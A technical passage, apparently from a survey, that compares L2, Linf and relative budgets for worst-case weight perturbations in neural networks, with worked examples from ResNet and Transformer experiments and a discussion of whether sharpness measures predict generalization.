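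The $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms are related in the same way, with $\|a\|_2\le\|a\|_1\le\sqrt{k}\,\|a\|_2$. In general, for $p<q$,

$$\|a\|_q\;\le\;\|a\|_p\;\le\;k^{1/p-1/q}\,\|a\|_q .$$

If at most $n$ weights may change, $n$ replaces $k$. When $n = 100$, for example, the $L_2$ norm of a change is at most ten times its $L_\infty$ norm.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p \geq 1$*, use these inequalities to work out when neither of two norm balls contains the other, so that each attacker can make changes the other cannot. They study changes to inputs, but the geometry is the same for weights. For an $L_2$ radius $\varepsilon_2$ and an $L_\infty$ radius $\varepsilon_\infty$, this happens when $\varepsilon_\infty<\varepsilon_2<\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_\infty$. With $k=42.5$ million weights and $\varepsilon_\infty=0.00005$, every $L_2$ radius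 between 0.00005 and 0.326 satisfies this condition. Croce and Hein compared $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ attacks on normally trained image classifiers and found that no adversarial image from either attack lay within the other attack's ball.

### What "equal budgets" can mean

The most cautious rule is to choose the radii so that one ball contains the other. An $L_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon_\infty$ just fits inside the $L_\infty$ cube, and one of radius $\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_\infty$ just encloses it. A network that withstands every change in the larger set also withstands every change in the smaller one, whatever the shape of the loss. Zhang and colleagues use this in a theorem that bounds a network's loss on new data by the sum of its training loss, the average rise in loss over an $L_2$ sphere, and a term that shrinks as the training set grows. They extend the bound to other $L_p$ norms by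 fitting an $L_2$ sphere inside the $L_p$ ball. The rule's guarantees are always valid but very weak. For example, if a network withstands every $L_\infty$ change of 0.00005, the rule guarantees only an $L_2$ radius of 0.00005.

If the loss is linear, guarantees under two norms can be combined into a much stronger one. A linear function that stays below a limit at two points also stays below it on the line segment between them. A network that withstands every change in an $L_1$ ball and every change in an $L_\infty$ ball therefore withstands every weighted average of such changes. Croce and Hein calculate the largest $L_2$ ball that fits inside this enlarged set. When $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$ is a whole number, its radius is $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$, which does not depend on the number of weights. With $\varepsilon_1=0.2$ and $\varepsilon_\infty=0.00005$, the radius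 is 0.0032, or 63 times that of the largest $L_2$ ball inside the $L_\infty$ ball alone. The networks that Croce and Hein study are exactly linear in their inputs within small regions, but not in their weights, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. For weight changes, the result therefore holds only to first order.

Another rule sets $\varepsilon_2=\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_\infty$, which gives both attacks the same $L_2$ length. This suits questions about the shape of the loss surface, such as how much faster the loss rises along the gradient than along the gradient's signs. It is a poor way to find out which norm gives the harsher test, because to first order the $L_2$ attack always does at least as much damage. No direction raises the loss faster per unit of $L_2$ length than the gradient.

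One could also give the two balls equal volume. The cube has volume $(2\varepsilon_\infty)^k$ and the $L_2$ ball has volume $\pi^{k/2}\varepsilon_2^k/\Gamma(k/2+1)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $k$, these are equal when

$$\varepsilon_2\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi e}}\,\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_\infty\approx0.484\,\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_\infty .$$

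Matching volumes gives both attackers the same amount of space to choose from, but the two regions barely overlap. Nearly every point in the cube is about $0.577\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_\infty$ from the centre, which puts it outside the ball. At nearly every point in the ball, about 4% of the weights change by more than $\varepsilon_\infty$, which puts it outside the cube. Volume is also extremely sensitive to the radius. With 42.5 million weights, increasing the radius by one part in a million multiplies the volume by about $3\times10^{18}$. Volume can be relevant to arguments about what share of nearby networks work well, but a worst-case attacker needs only one point.

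If each of $k$ weights changes by a uniformly random amount between $-\varepsilon_\infty$ and $\varepsilon_\infty$, the average squared change is $\varepsilon_\infty^2/3$, so the length of the whole change is close to $\sqrt{k/3}\,\varepsilon_\infty$, or $0.577\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_\infty$. Matching this length is appropriate for random noise, because the average damage from small noise depends on its squared length and the curvature of the loss. In Zhang and colleagues' object detector, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 lowered the score from 74.9 to 68.0, and uniform noise of up to 0.002 lowered it to 69.8. These two noises are about equally long, because the uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.00115.

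The match fails when the damage is severe. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise of up to 0.01 left 17.1% accuracy, while Gaussian noise 1.7 times as long left 21.3%. This rule also has little bearing on deliberate attacks, which use the most damaging signs instead of random ones.

The remaining two rules match the damage instead of the geometry. To first order, the damage is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient, so the two attacks are equally harmful when

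$$\varepsilon_2=\varepsilon_\infty\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}.$$

This conversion takes only one gradient to compute and is the natural choice for very small budgets. However, the gradient differs between networks, so the same $L_\infty$ budget converts to a different $L_2$ budget for each. Ranking networks by their accuracy at the converted budgets therefore compares them under $L_2$ budgets of different sizes.

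Alternatively, one can run an attack under each norm and find the budgets at which both leave the network with the same accuracy. This works for budgets of any size and is useful for making two attacks similarly difficult before comparing something else, such as which layers fail first. It cannot show which norm is harsher, because it makes the attacks equally harsh by design. The matched budgets also hold only for the network, attack method and score used to find them.

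### ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues report enough results to try these rules on a real network. They studied image classification on CIFAR-10, object detection on PASCAL VOC 2007, and translation from English to Vietnamese and from German to English. The image tasks used ResNet-101 and the translation tasks used Transformers. For each task they trained an ordinary model and a defended one, then tested both against single-step and multi-step attacks, random noise and rounding. They tried most attacks at three budgets, which they chose separately for each norm and task. They repeated the measurements on unattacked models three times but give no spread for the attacked models, so small differences between attacks may be due to chance.

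The results below are for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which scored 94.5% before any attack.

| Single-step $L_2$ budget | Accuracy | Single-step $L_\infty$ budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.8% | 0.00005 | 81.0% |
| 0.2 | 49.7% | 0.0001 | 43.2% |
| 0.5 | 19.7% | 0.0002 | 24.5% |

The two attacks in the first row did almost the same damage. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of weights, which we need to compare the attacks' lengths. The standard ResNet-101 for ImageNet has about 44.5 million, including about 2 million in an output layer for a thousand classes. A ten-class version needs only about 20,000 in that layer, which leaves about 42.5 million in total. The $L_\infty$ change of 0.00005 is therefore about 0.326 long, compared with 0.1 for the $L_2$ change. Zhang and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their figures that the $L_\infty$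 attack used roughly three times the length to do almost the same damage.

The next table converts the $L_\infty$ budget of 0.00005 to an $L_2$ budget under each rule. The last column gives accuracies interpolated between the tested $L_2$ budgets, except in the first row, where the budget is far too small to affect accuracy.

| Matching rule | $L_2$ budget | Accuracy under the $L_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|
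| $L_2$ ball fits inside the cube | 0.00005 | about 94% |
| Equal measured damage | 0.105 | 81% |
| Equal volume | 0.158 | about 64% |
| Equal length of a random draw | 0.188 | about 54% |
| Equal length of the worst change, or $L_2$ ball encloses the cube | 0.326 | about 37% |

The $L_\infty$ attack left 81.0%. It is clearly harsher than the $L_2$ attack by the rule in the first row, but the $L_2$ attack is harsher by the rules in the last three rows, by 17 to 44 percentage points. A claim that networks are more vulnerable under one norm than another means little unless it comes with a rule for matching the budgets. The table has no row for equal first-order damage because that rule requires two norms of this network's gradient, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

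### How concentrated the gradient is

To first order, a single property of the gradient determines how much longer the $L_\infty$ change has to be. Define the concentration ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{k}\,\|g\|_2}.$$

The value of $\rho$ is 1 when all the slopes have the same magnitude and falls to $1/\sqrt{k}$ when only one weight has a nonzero slope, so a low value means the gradient is concentrated in a few weights. The rule for equal first-order damage becomes $\varepsilon_2=\rho\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_\infty$. Since the $L_\infty$ change has length $\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_\infty$, it is $1/\rho$ times as long as the $L_2$ change that does the same damage. If the first-order formula held for ResNet-101 at these budgets, a gap of 3.1 would imply a $\rho$ of about 0.32.

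The $L_\infty$ attack needs the extra length because it also moves the many weights whose slopes are nearly flat, which does little damage.

A ratio as low as 0.32 is possible even when thousands or millions of weights have steep slopes. If one weight in a thousand had a slope 100 times as steep as the rest, $\rho$ would be 0.33, and in ResNet-101 that is 42,500 steep weights. If a fraction $f$ of the weights had equal slopes and the others had none, $\rho$ would be $\sqrt{f}$, so a ratio of 0.32 would mean that about a tenth of the weights, over four million, had nonzero slopes.

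Researchers who study training methods have measured a closely related quantity. An optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its slope, takes the same step as the single-step $L_\infty$ attack but in the opposite direction, to lower the loss. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) analyse such an optimiser in *signSGD* and define the density of a vector as $\|v\|_1^2/(k\|v\|_2^2)$, which for the gradient is $\rho^2$. According to their theory, the sign method should do better than ordinary gradient descent when the gradient is at least as dense as its random noise and the curvature. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and computed the exact gradient over the whole training set at the start of every epoch (one pass through the data). The gradient was dense throughout training, and they found preliminary evidence that it is also dense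 in other networks and datasets.

*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) warns against assuming that the density stays above a fixed level at all weight settings, and treats the density's effect as an empirical question. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) extends the density to matrices by using singular values in place of vector entries.

More recently, Li, Dong and Lin (2025) tracked both gradient norms in larger networks while studying how fast the optimiser AdamW converges. They trained ResNet-50 on two image datasets and GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text. In all three runs, $\|g\|_1$ was of the order of $\sqrt{k}\,\|g\|_2$, so $\rho$ was not close to zero. As a benchmark, they show that slopes drawn from a Gaussian distribution give a ratio of about $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80. With such a gradient, the $L_\infty$ change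 would need to be only 1.25 times as long as the $L_2$ change, well short of the threefold gap in ResNet-101.

These results suggest that a few dominant weights do not explain the whole gap, but the gradient could still be quite concentrated. A ratio of 0.32 corresponds to a density of 0.10, which is much lower than the Gaussian value of 0.64 but still about four million times the density of a gradient with only one nonzero slope. This ratio is compatible with both "dense" and "of the order of $\sqrt{k}$". The gradient also changes during training, and the attacks on ResNet-101 used a finished network. Computing $\rho$ for that network would be a direct test and would take one pass through the training data.

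### A larger gap in two other networks

The same calculation for the German–English Transformer gives a much larger gap. Zhang and colleagues again give no parameter count, but they name the design and give a vocabulary size of 10,149. With the usual layer sizes for that design and one shared table of word vectors, the network has about 36.7 million weights. This estimate could be off by several million without much effect, because the calculation uses only its square root. An $L_\infty$ change of 0.001 then has an $L_2$ length of about 6.1. The translation score was 32.01 with that change and 31.85 with an $L_2$ change of length only 0.5.

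Sun and colleagues provide a third case, a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The standard ten-class version has about 21.3 million weights. The table compares all three networks under single-step attacks. Each row pairs a tested $L_\infty$ budget with the interpolated $L_2$ budget that leaves the network with the same score.

| Network | $L_\infty$ budget | Score left | Length of the $L_\infty$ change | $L_2$ budget for the same score | Ratio of lengths |
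|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.00005 | 81.0% | 0.33 | 0.105 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.0001 | 43.2% | 0.65 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.0002 | 24.5% | 1.30 | 0.45 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.0001 | 93.3% | 0.46 | just under 0.05 | over 9 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.001 | 36.1% | 4.6 | 0.38 | 12 |
| Transformer | 0.001 | 32.01 | 6.1 | 0.48 | 13 |
| Transformer | 0.002 | 24.66 | 12.1 | 0.68 | 18 |

There is evidently no standard conversion between $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ budgets, even for networks of the same family on the same task. ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 are image classifiers tested on the same dataset, but ResNet-34's gap is close to the Transformer's. This does not fit the explanation, suggested by the two networks from Zhang and colleagues, that gradients are more concentrated in language networks than in image networks.

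The two image classifiers also show that the choice of norm can greatly affect a comparison between networks. Under an $L_2$ budget of 0.1, ResNet-34 kept 89.8% accuracy and ResNet-101 kept 82.8%, a gap of seven points. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.0001, they kept 93.3% and 43.2%, a gap of fifty points. This is partly because ResNet-101 has twice as many weights, so the same $L_\infty$ budget allows a change 1.4 times as long. A less concentrated gradient would explain the rest, because an $L_\infty$ attack does more damage per unit of length when the gradient is spread more evenly across the weights.

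For the Transformer, a gap of 13 would imply a $\rho$ of about 0.08. For a ratio that low, one weight in a thousand would need a slope about 600 times as steep as the rest. Rare words could explain only a little of this unevenness. The training data seldom use their word vectors, but word vectors make up only about 14% of this network, and $\rho$ would fall by only 7% even if all of them had zero slope. Normalization layers are a more plausible source, since they have few weights and Sun and colleagues found them to be the most sensitive. However, neither group reports $\rho$ for the networks in the table.

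### Why the gap may not come from the gradient alone

These budgets are too large for the first-order formula to be accurate. On ResNet-101, an attack with several steps did far more damage than one with a single step at the same $L_2$ budget of 0.1. If the loss were linear within the ball, the extra steps could not have increased the damage.

Curvature could produce part of the gap even if the slopes were fairly uniform. Close to a minimum, the gradient tends to be larger in directions of high curvature, because the slope in each direction is the curvature there times the distance from the minimum. An $L_2$ attack follows the gradient, so the loss rises faster than expected from the slope alone. An $L_\infty$ attack keeps only the signs of the gradient's components, which spreads much of its length over flatter directions. The true $\rho$ would then be higher than the ratios in the table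 suggest.

The gap remains under stronger attacks that take several steps. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.00005 left ResNet-101 at 62.6%, and an $L_2$ budget of about 0.09 would do the same. The $L_\infty$ change was at most 3.7 times as long as the $L_2$ change, and less if some weights did not reach the limit. For the Transformer, the ratio is at most about 12.

Matching budgets by accuracy is also different from matching them by loss. The loss can rise considerably before a classifier's prediction changes, and it can keep rising after accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing. An attack that raises the loss slightly on many images could reduce accuracy more than one that raises it enormously on a few, even if its average rise in loss is smaller. The length ratios might therefore be different if the budgets were matched by loss, which is what the first-order formula predicts.

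The norm inequalities also show that some of Zhang and colleagues' results conflict. In one multi-step attack, they allowed at most 100 weights of ResNet-101 to change, by up to 0.0005 each, and accuracy fell to 12.8%. Such a change has an $L_2$ norm of at most $0.0005\times\sqrt{100}=0.005$, so it lies well inside an $L_2$ ball of radius 0.02. Yet their multi-step $L_2$ attack with a budget of 0.02 left accuracy at 94.0%. The results on the other three tasks conflict in the same way. Either the $L_2$ attack missed a far more harmful change, or the first attack changed more than 100 weights. The second explanation seems more likely, because Sun and colleagues changed the 100 weights of ResNet-34 with the steepest gradients by 1 each, two thousand times as far, without visible harm. If the first is right, much smaller $L_2$ budgets could do the same damage, and the true gaps are wider than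 the table shows.

The networks in the table are also tiny by 2026 standards, and the conversion matters more for larger ones. Chen and colleagues' attacks on language models with seven or eight billion weights compared random and worst-case changes of equal $L_2$ length, so they don't show how $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ budgets compare. For a model with seven billion weights, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.00005 allows changes with an $L_2$ length of up to about 4.2. To first order, the $L_2$ budget that does equal damage would be 3.3 if the model's gradient were spread as evenly across the weights as a Gaussian one, and 0.33 if it were as concentrated as the Transformer's results suggest.

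## Budgets relative to the size of the weights

A neural network can compute the same function with many different sets of weights. Under a fixed $L_1$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ budget, one set can therefore look robust while an equivalent set looks fragile. A relative budget limits each change in proportion to the size of the weights it alters. This removes the dependence on scale, and it also keeps weights near zero almost fixed.

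### One function, two sets of weights

A network with one input $x$, one hidden unit and one output can be written as $f(x)=w_2\max(0,w_1x)$. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the ReLU, a very common nonlinear function. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so we can multiply $w_1$ by 10 and divide $w_2$ by 10 without changing the network's output. With $(w_1,w_2)$ equal to either $(1,1)$ or $(10,0.1)$, the network outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

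Now suppose an attacker with a budget of 0.1 wants to lower the output at $x=1$, which is 1 for both networks.

| Norm | Lowest output, weights (1, 1) | Lowest output, weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 0.90 | 0 |
| $L_2$ | 0.86 | 0 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.81 | 0 |

In the second network, the attacker sets $w_2$ to zero, which makes the output 0 for every input. Only an $L_0$ budget with no size limit is unaffected by rescaling, because rescaling does not affect how many weights the attacker changes.

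Dinh et al. (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that this works for ReLU networks in general. For any $L_2$ radius, they shrink one layer until the norm of its weights equals the radius and enlarge another layer to compensate. The $L_2$ ball of that radius around the new weights then contains a network in which the shrunken layer is zero and the output is constant. The rescaled network makes the same predictions as the original, so it generalizes equally well, but its sharpness is high.

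Multiplying a layer's weights by $c$ divides the slopes with respect to those weights by $c$ and the curvatures by $c^2$. In the example, the slopes of the output at $x=1$ change from (1, 1) to (0.1, 10). Dinh and colleagues use this to make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian as large as they like. In a deeper network, they can raise many eigenvalues at once by enlarging the layer with the fewest weights and shrinking all the others.

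Batch normalization adjusts the signals in each channel to a standard mean and spread. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that one can rescale a layer that feeds into batch normalization without changing the network's function, even with no compensating change elsewhere. When training resumed on a rescaled network, however, the large gradients could push it towards a different function.

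Ordinary training may not produce such lopsided weights. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1). Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suggest that weight decay keeps the layers balanced. That would explain why the plain length of the weight vector helped predict generalization in some of their networks. Even balanced networks can differ in overall scale, though, if they were trained with different amounts of weight decay.

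### Budgets per layer and per filter

Wu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, give each layer $l$ its own budget, proportional to the length of that layer's weights:

$$\|a_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\| .$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, the weights (1, 1) can each move by up to 0.1, and the weights (10, 0.1) can move by up to 1 and 0.01. The lowest output at $x=1$ is then 0.81 for both pairs. Besides this symmetry, Wu and colleagues give a practical reason for relative budgets: weights differ so much in size between layers that no single fixed budget suits them all.

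A layerwise budget accounts for rescaling only when every weight in a layer is multiplied by the same factor. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit can be rescaled by a different factor. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units, and all four weights are 1. It outputs 2 at $x=1$, and an attacker with a 10% layerwise $L_2$ budget can lower this to 1.62. Now multiply the weight into the first unit by 10 and divide the weight out of it by 10, which leaves the output unchanged. The layers become (10, 1) and (0.1, 1), with $L_2$ norms of 10.05 and 1.005, so the attacker can change them by 1.005 and 0.1005. That is enough to set the 1 in the first layer and the 0.1 in the second layer to zero, which removes one connection from each hidden unit and lowers the output to 0.

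Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, reject layerwise budgets because they fail this kind of test. ASAM stands for adaptive sharpness-aware minimization, a version of SAM with a relative budget. One of the budgets they consider works with filters, the groups of weights that each produce one output channel of a convolution layer. They divide the change to each filter $f_j$ by the filter's length and apply a single budget to the result. Under $L_2$, this gives

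$$\sum_j \frac{\|a_j\|_2^2}{\|f_j\|_2^2}\le\gamma^2 ,$$

where $a_j$ is the change to filter $j$. They divide the change to any weight outside a filter by that weight's own size. Wu and colleagues use filter lengths in a similar way to plot the loss around a network, scaling each part of a random direction to match the filter it changes.

A filterwise budget cancels any rescaling that multiplies all the weights in a filter by the same number. It does not fully cancel unit-by-unit rescaling in general, although Kwon and colleagues describe it as doing so. If a rescaling makes one channel's output ten times as large, it compensates by dividing the weights applied to that channel by ten, and these are only a small part of each filter in the next layer. The lengths of those filters hardly change, so the shrunken weights can still move almost as far as before.

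### Elementwise budgets

The elementwise version, which Kwon and colleagues adopted for most of their experiments, divides each weight's change by that weight's own size:

$$\Big(\sum_i \Big|\frac{a_i}{w_i}\Big|^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\gamma .$$

Under $L_\infty$, this means that no weight can change by more than a fraction $\gamma$ of its size.

To show that rescaling does not affect this budget, suppose a rescaling multiplies each weight $w_i$ by a positive number $c_i$ and leaves the function unchanged, whatever the weights are. Any change $a$ to the original network corresponds to a change to the rescaled network with entries $c_ia_i$. Both changes use the same amount of the budget, because $c_ia_i/(c_iw_i)=a_i/w_i$. They also produce the same loss, because the resulting weights $c_iw_i+c_ia_i=c_i(w_i+a_i)$ are a rescaled copy of $w+a$. Every permitted change to one network therefore has an equally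 harmful counterpart in the other, so the worst-case damage is the same for both.

To find the worst change to first order, treat the relative change $a_i/|w_i|$ as the variable. Its slope is $|w_i|g_i$, so the formulas for fixed budgets apply with $|w_i|g_i$ in place of $g_i$. Converting back to ordinary changes gives

$$a_i=\gamma\,\frac{w_i^2g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2g_j^2}}\quad(L_2),\qquad a_i=\gamma\,|w_i|\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\quad(L_\infty).$$

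Take the earlier gradient $g=(3,1,1,1)$ and suppose that the weights are $(0.1,1,1,2)$. With a budget of 0.1, the worst changes are as follows.

| Budget | Worst change | Rise in loss | Part due to the first weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $L_2$ | (0.087, 0.029, 0.029, 0.029) | 0.346 | 75% |
| Relative $L_2$ | (0.001, 0.041, 0.041, 0.162) | 0.247 | 1% |
| Fixed $L_\infty$ | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 50% |
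| Relative $L_\infty$ | (0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.43 | 7% |

The first weight has the steepest slope but is the smallest, so changing it does little damage under a relative budget. Under relative $L_2$, most of the damage now comes from changing the largest weight. In general, if two weights have the same slope and one is a tenth the size of the other, the smaller one moves a tenth as far as the larger under relative $L_\infty$ and a hundredth as far under relative $L_2$.

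### Weights near zero

A relative $L_\infty$ budget below 1 prevents any weight from reaching zero or changing sign. At a budget of 1, the attacker can set every weight to zero, so the test no longer distinguishes good networks from bad ones. A relative $L_2$ budget of 1 lets the attacker set any single weight to zero, however large it is. In some language models, zeroing a super weight in this way would be enough to destroy the model.

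Protecting small weights can help training. Kwon and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $|w_1\max(0,w_2)-0.04|$, starting from the weights (0.3, 0.033). SAM with a fixed radius of 0.05 perturbs the second weight to about $-0.017$. The ReLU then outputs zero, the gradient vanishes and training stops. ASAM scales each weight's perturbation to the weight's size, and it reaches the minimum from any starting point if its radius is below $\sqrt2$.

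A limit based on a weight's current size can be quite wrong for deliberate attacks and memory faults. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit of a zero weight turns it into 2. A purely elementwise relative budget rules out this change at any value of $\gamma$, because it allows no change to a zero weight. Yet that weight might connect a unit that detects a rare pattern to a class score, in which case the change could give an attacker control of the prediction. A network could therefore pass tests at every $\gamma$ and still be open to this attack. A fixed $L_\infty$ budget of 2 would include the change, but it would also let every other weight move by up to 2. An $L_0$ limit on the number of changed weights, combined with a generous limit on the size of each change, describes the attack better.

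Kwon and colleagues replace $|w_i|$ with $|w_i|+\eta$, with $\eta=0.01$, to avoid dividing by zero. Weights at zero can then move by up to $0.01\gamma$ under $L_\infty$. The constant also makes the protection against rescaling inexact. With $\gamma=0.1$, a weight of 0.001 can move by 0.0011, which is enough to reach zero, so shrinking a layer far below $\eta$ brings back the original problem. An $\eta$ of 0.01 is not negligible for real networks, since the weights in the widest convolution layers of ResNet-18 start out with a typical size of about 0.02 under a standard method of initialization.

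In some pruned networks, the zeros can't change, because the software stores only the surviving weights or keeps a mask over the others. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026) considers training under such a mask. They calculate that if a fraction $s$ of the weights is zero, the average change over the whole network at a fixed $L_2$ radius is about $\sqrt{1-s}$ times what it would be with no zeros. They therefore divide the radius by $\sqrt{1-s}$, which makes it 3.2 times as large when 90% of the weights are zero.

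That average counts the pruned weights, which do not move. If we average over only the remaining weights, a fixed radius already moves each about 3.2 times as far as in the full network, because the radius is spread over fewer weights. After the correction, each moves about ten times as far. Ueno and colleagues report that their method, which also changes how they choose the weights to prune, makes heavily pruned classifiers more robust to corrupted images. Larger changes to the remaining weights may well help training, but they do not make an attack on the pruned network comparable with one on the full network.

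### Sensitive components and a single global budget

A single budget can suit some parts of a network badly for reasons besides differences in weight size. The earlier finding that normalization layers are the most sensitive comes from tests in which Sun and colleagues changed at most ten weights in one component at a time, with the same $L_\infty$ limit for every component of a network (10 for ResNet-34 and 0.2 for the Transformer). They suggest that slightly changing the scale or shift of a signal in a normalization layer can disturb everything that follows. Attention layers, which let a Transformer combine information from different words, were relatively robust, but Sun and colleagues did not determine why.

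About 17,000 of ResNet-34's 21.3 million weights, or 0.08%, are normalization weights. If their slopes are as steep as these results suggest, an attack with a global $L_2$ budget, or one that can change only a few weights, will focus disproportionately on them. An uncapped $L_\infty$ attack moves them no further than any other weight, and the millions of convolution weights can contribute much more of the damage. The choice of norm can therefore determine whether a drop in accuracy comes mostly from the normalization layers or from the convolutions.

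An elementwise relative budget can make the imbalance worse. The scale weights in normalization layers usually start at 1, while many convolution weights start nearer 0.02. If they stay close to those values, a relative $L_\infty$ budget lets a scale weight move about 50 times as far as a convolution weight, even though the scale weight belongs to the more sensitive component. But Sun and colleagues tested limits that were very large compared with most weights, so the ranking of components by sensitivity might differ for small changes.

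Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its signals, also need separate treatment. They can be close to zero even when the signals are large, so a bias's own size is a poor guide to how much it can safely move. Kwon and colleagues point out that sharpness depends on shifts of the biases, and that removing this dependence requires a constant limit on them instead of a relative one. They left out a relative limit on the biases because it did not improve accuracy in their tests. Attacking each type of component separately, and reporting the damage for each, would show differences that a global budget hides.

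### Relative sharpness and test error

If flat minima generalize better, a measure of flatness should rank networks by how well they generalize, and a measure that depends on arbitrary scaling should rank them poorly. Kwon and colleagues tested this on networks trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout rates (dropout randomly switches off units during training). They compared each network's sharpness with its generalization gap, which is its loss on new data minus its loss on training data. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

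| Comparison | Norm | Fixed budget | Relative budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All networks | $L_2$ | 0.174 | 0.636 |
| All networks | $L_\infty$ | 0.257 | 0.616 |
| Only weight decay differs | $L_2$ | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Only weight decay differs | $L_\infty$ | −0.469 | 0.656 |

The relative budget helped most where weight decay differed. This fits the rescaling argument, since weight decay shrinks the weights, which makes a fixed budget larger relative to them. The choice between $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ mattered much less than the choice between a fixed and a relative budget.

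The result did not carry over to larger networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet with different settings. The models' test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. For the main comparison, they measured worst-case sharpness under a relative $L_\infty$ budget of 0.002, so each weight could move by at most 0.2% of its size. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, depending on how they treated the scale of the network's output scores.

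That scale matters because a relative budget does not correct for it. Suppose a two-class classifier scores the right class 2 points above the wrong one, and a 10% change to its last layer cuts the lead to 1.8. The cross-entropy loss then rises by 0.026. If we first multiply the last layer by 10, every prediction stays the same, but the 10% change cuts the lead from 20 to 18 and raises the loss by only 0.00000001, so the network looks about two million times flatter. To prevent this, Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured sharpness after dividing each set of scores by its standard deviation. On the 56 transformers, this version separated networks trained with dropout or a related technique from those trained without, but the two groups did not differ consistently in test error. Without the correction, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.

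They found no better support in networks that start from a pretrained model. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, relative sharpness did not identify those with the lowest ImageNet error. On sketches and other unusual images, flatter versions did consistently worse. They also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. On one set of difficult sentences, the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but their correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

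Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether large datasets or incomplete training explained these failures by training 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and keeping only networks with at most 1% training error. They compared 12 definitions of sharpness, including $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, fixed and relative budgets, and average and worst-case changes. Relative $L_\infty$ sharpness correlated strongly with test error among ResNets trained with the same image augmentations. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the treatment of the output scores, and for the transformers it was as low as −0.68. The other definitions led to similar conclusions.

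The learning rate probably explains part of this pattern. Networks trained with higher learning rates tended to be flatter. A high learning rate can help a network trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning it can destroy useful features the network already has. Flatness would then appear to predict good generalization in networks trained from scratch and bad generalization in fine-tuned ones.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also analysed a linear predictor simple enough to solve exactly, in which each coefficient $\beta_i$ is the product of two weights, $u_iv_i$. At a minimum of the loss, with suitably standardised data, fixed-budget sharpness depends on $u_i^2+v_i^2$, which rescaling can alter without changing $\beta_i$. Relative sharpness depends only on the coefficients, but different versions measure different properties of them. The table compares two possible solutions. The "ratio" budget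 lets each weight move in proportion to the square root of the ratio of its size to its partner's. All values omit a common factor that depends on the radius.

| Relative sharpness for a small radius | Coefficients (4, 0, 0, 0) | Coefficients (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio budget, average change | 4 | 8 |
| Ratio budget, worst change | 4 | 2 |
| Elementwise budget, average change | 16 | 16 |
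| Elementwise budget, worst change | 16 | 4 |

Rescaling leaves all four measures unchanged, but they disagree about which solution is flatter. If only a few inputs matter, the first solution is more plausible, and only the measure in the top row favours it. If all the inputs matter equally, the worst-case measures favour the right solution. The best definition of sharpness therefore depends on the data, so no single relative norm predicts generalization on all data.

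### Newer measures

Research since then has looked for better measures that still survive rescaling. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, use the eigenvalues of the Hessian for a single layer. They divide each eigenvalue by the total to get shares $p_i$ and define the layer's sharpness as

$$-\frac{1}{1-r}\log\sum_i p_i^{\,r},$$

where the order $r$ determines how much the largest shares count. Rescaling the layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same number, so the shares stay the same. Rescaling its units separately can still alter them.

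Across several image classifiers, Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than the sharpness measures behind SAM and ASAM did. Zhang, Sun and Liu plotted results for the Rényi order that gave the highest correlation. This favours their measure, though they also searched 13 radii for SAM and ASAM. Rényi sharpness does not estimate damage, because a layer whose two eigenvalues are both 100 gets the same score as one whose eigenvalues are both 1, although the same small change can do 100 times as much harm to the first layer.

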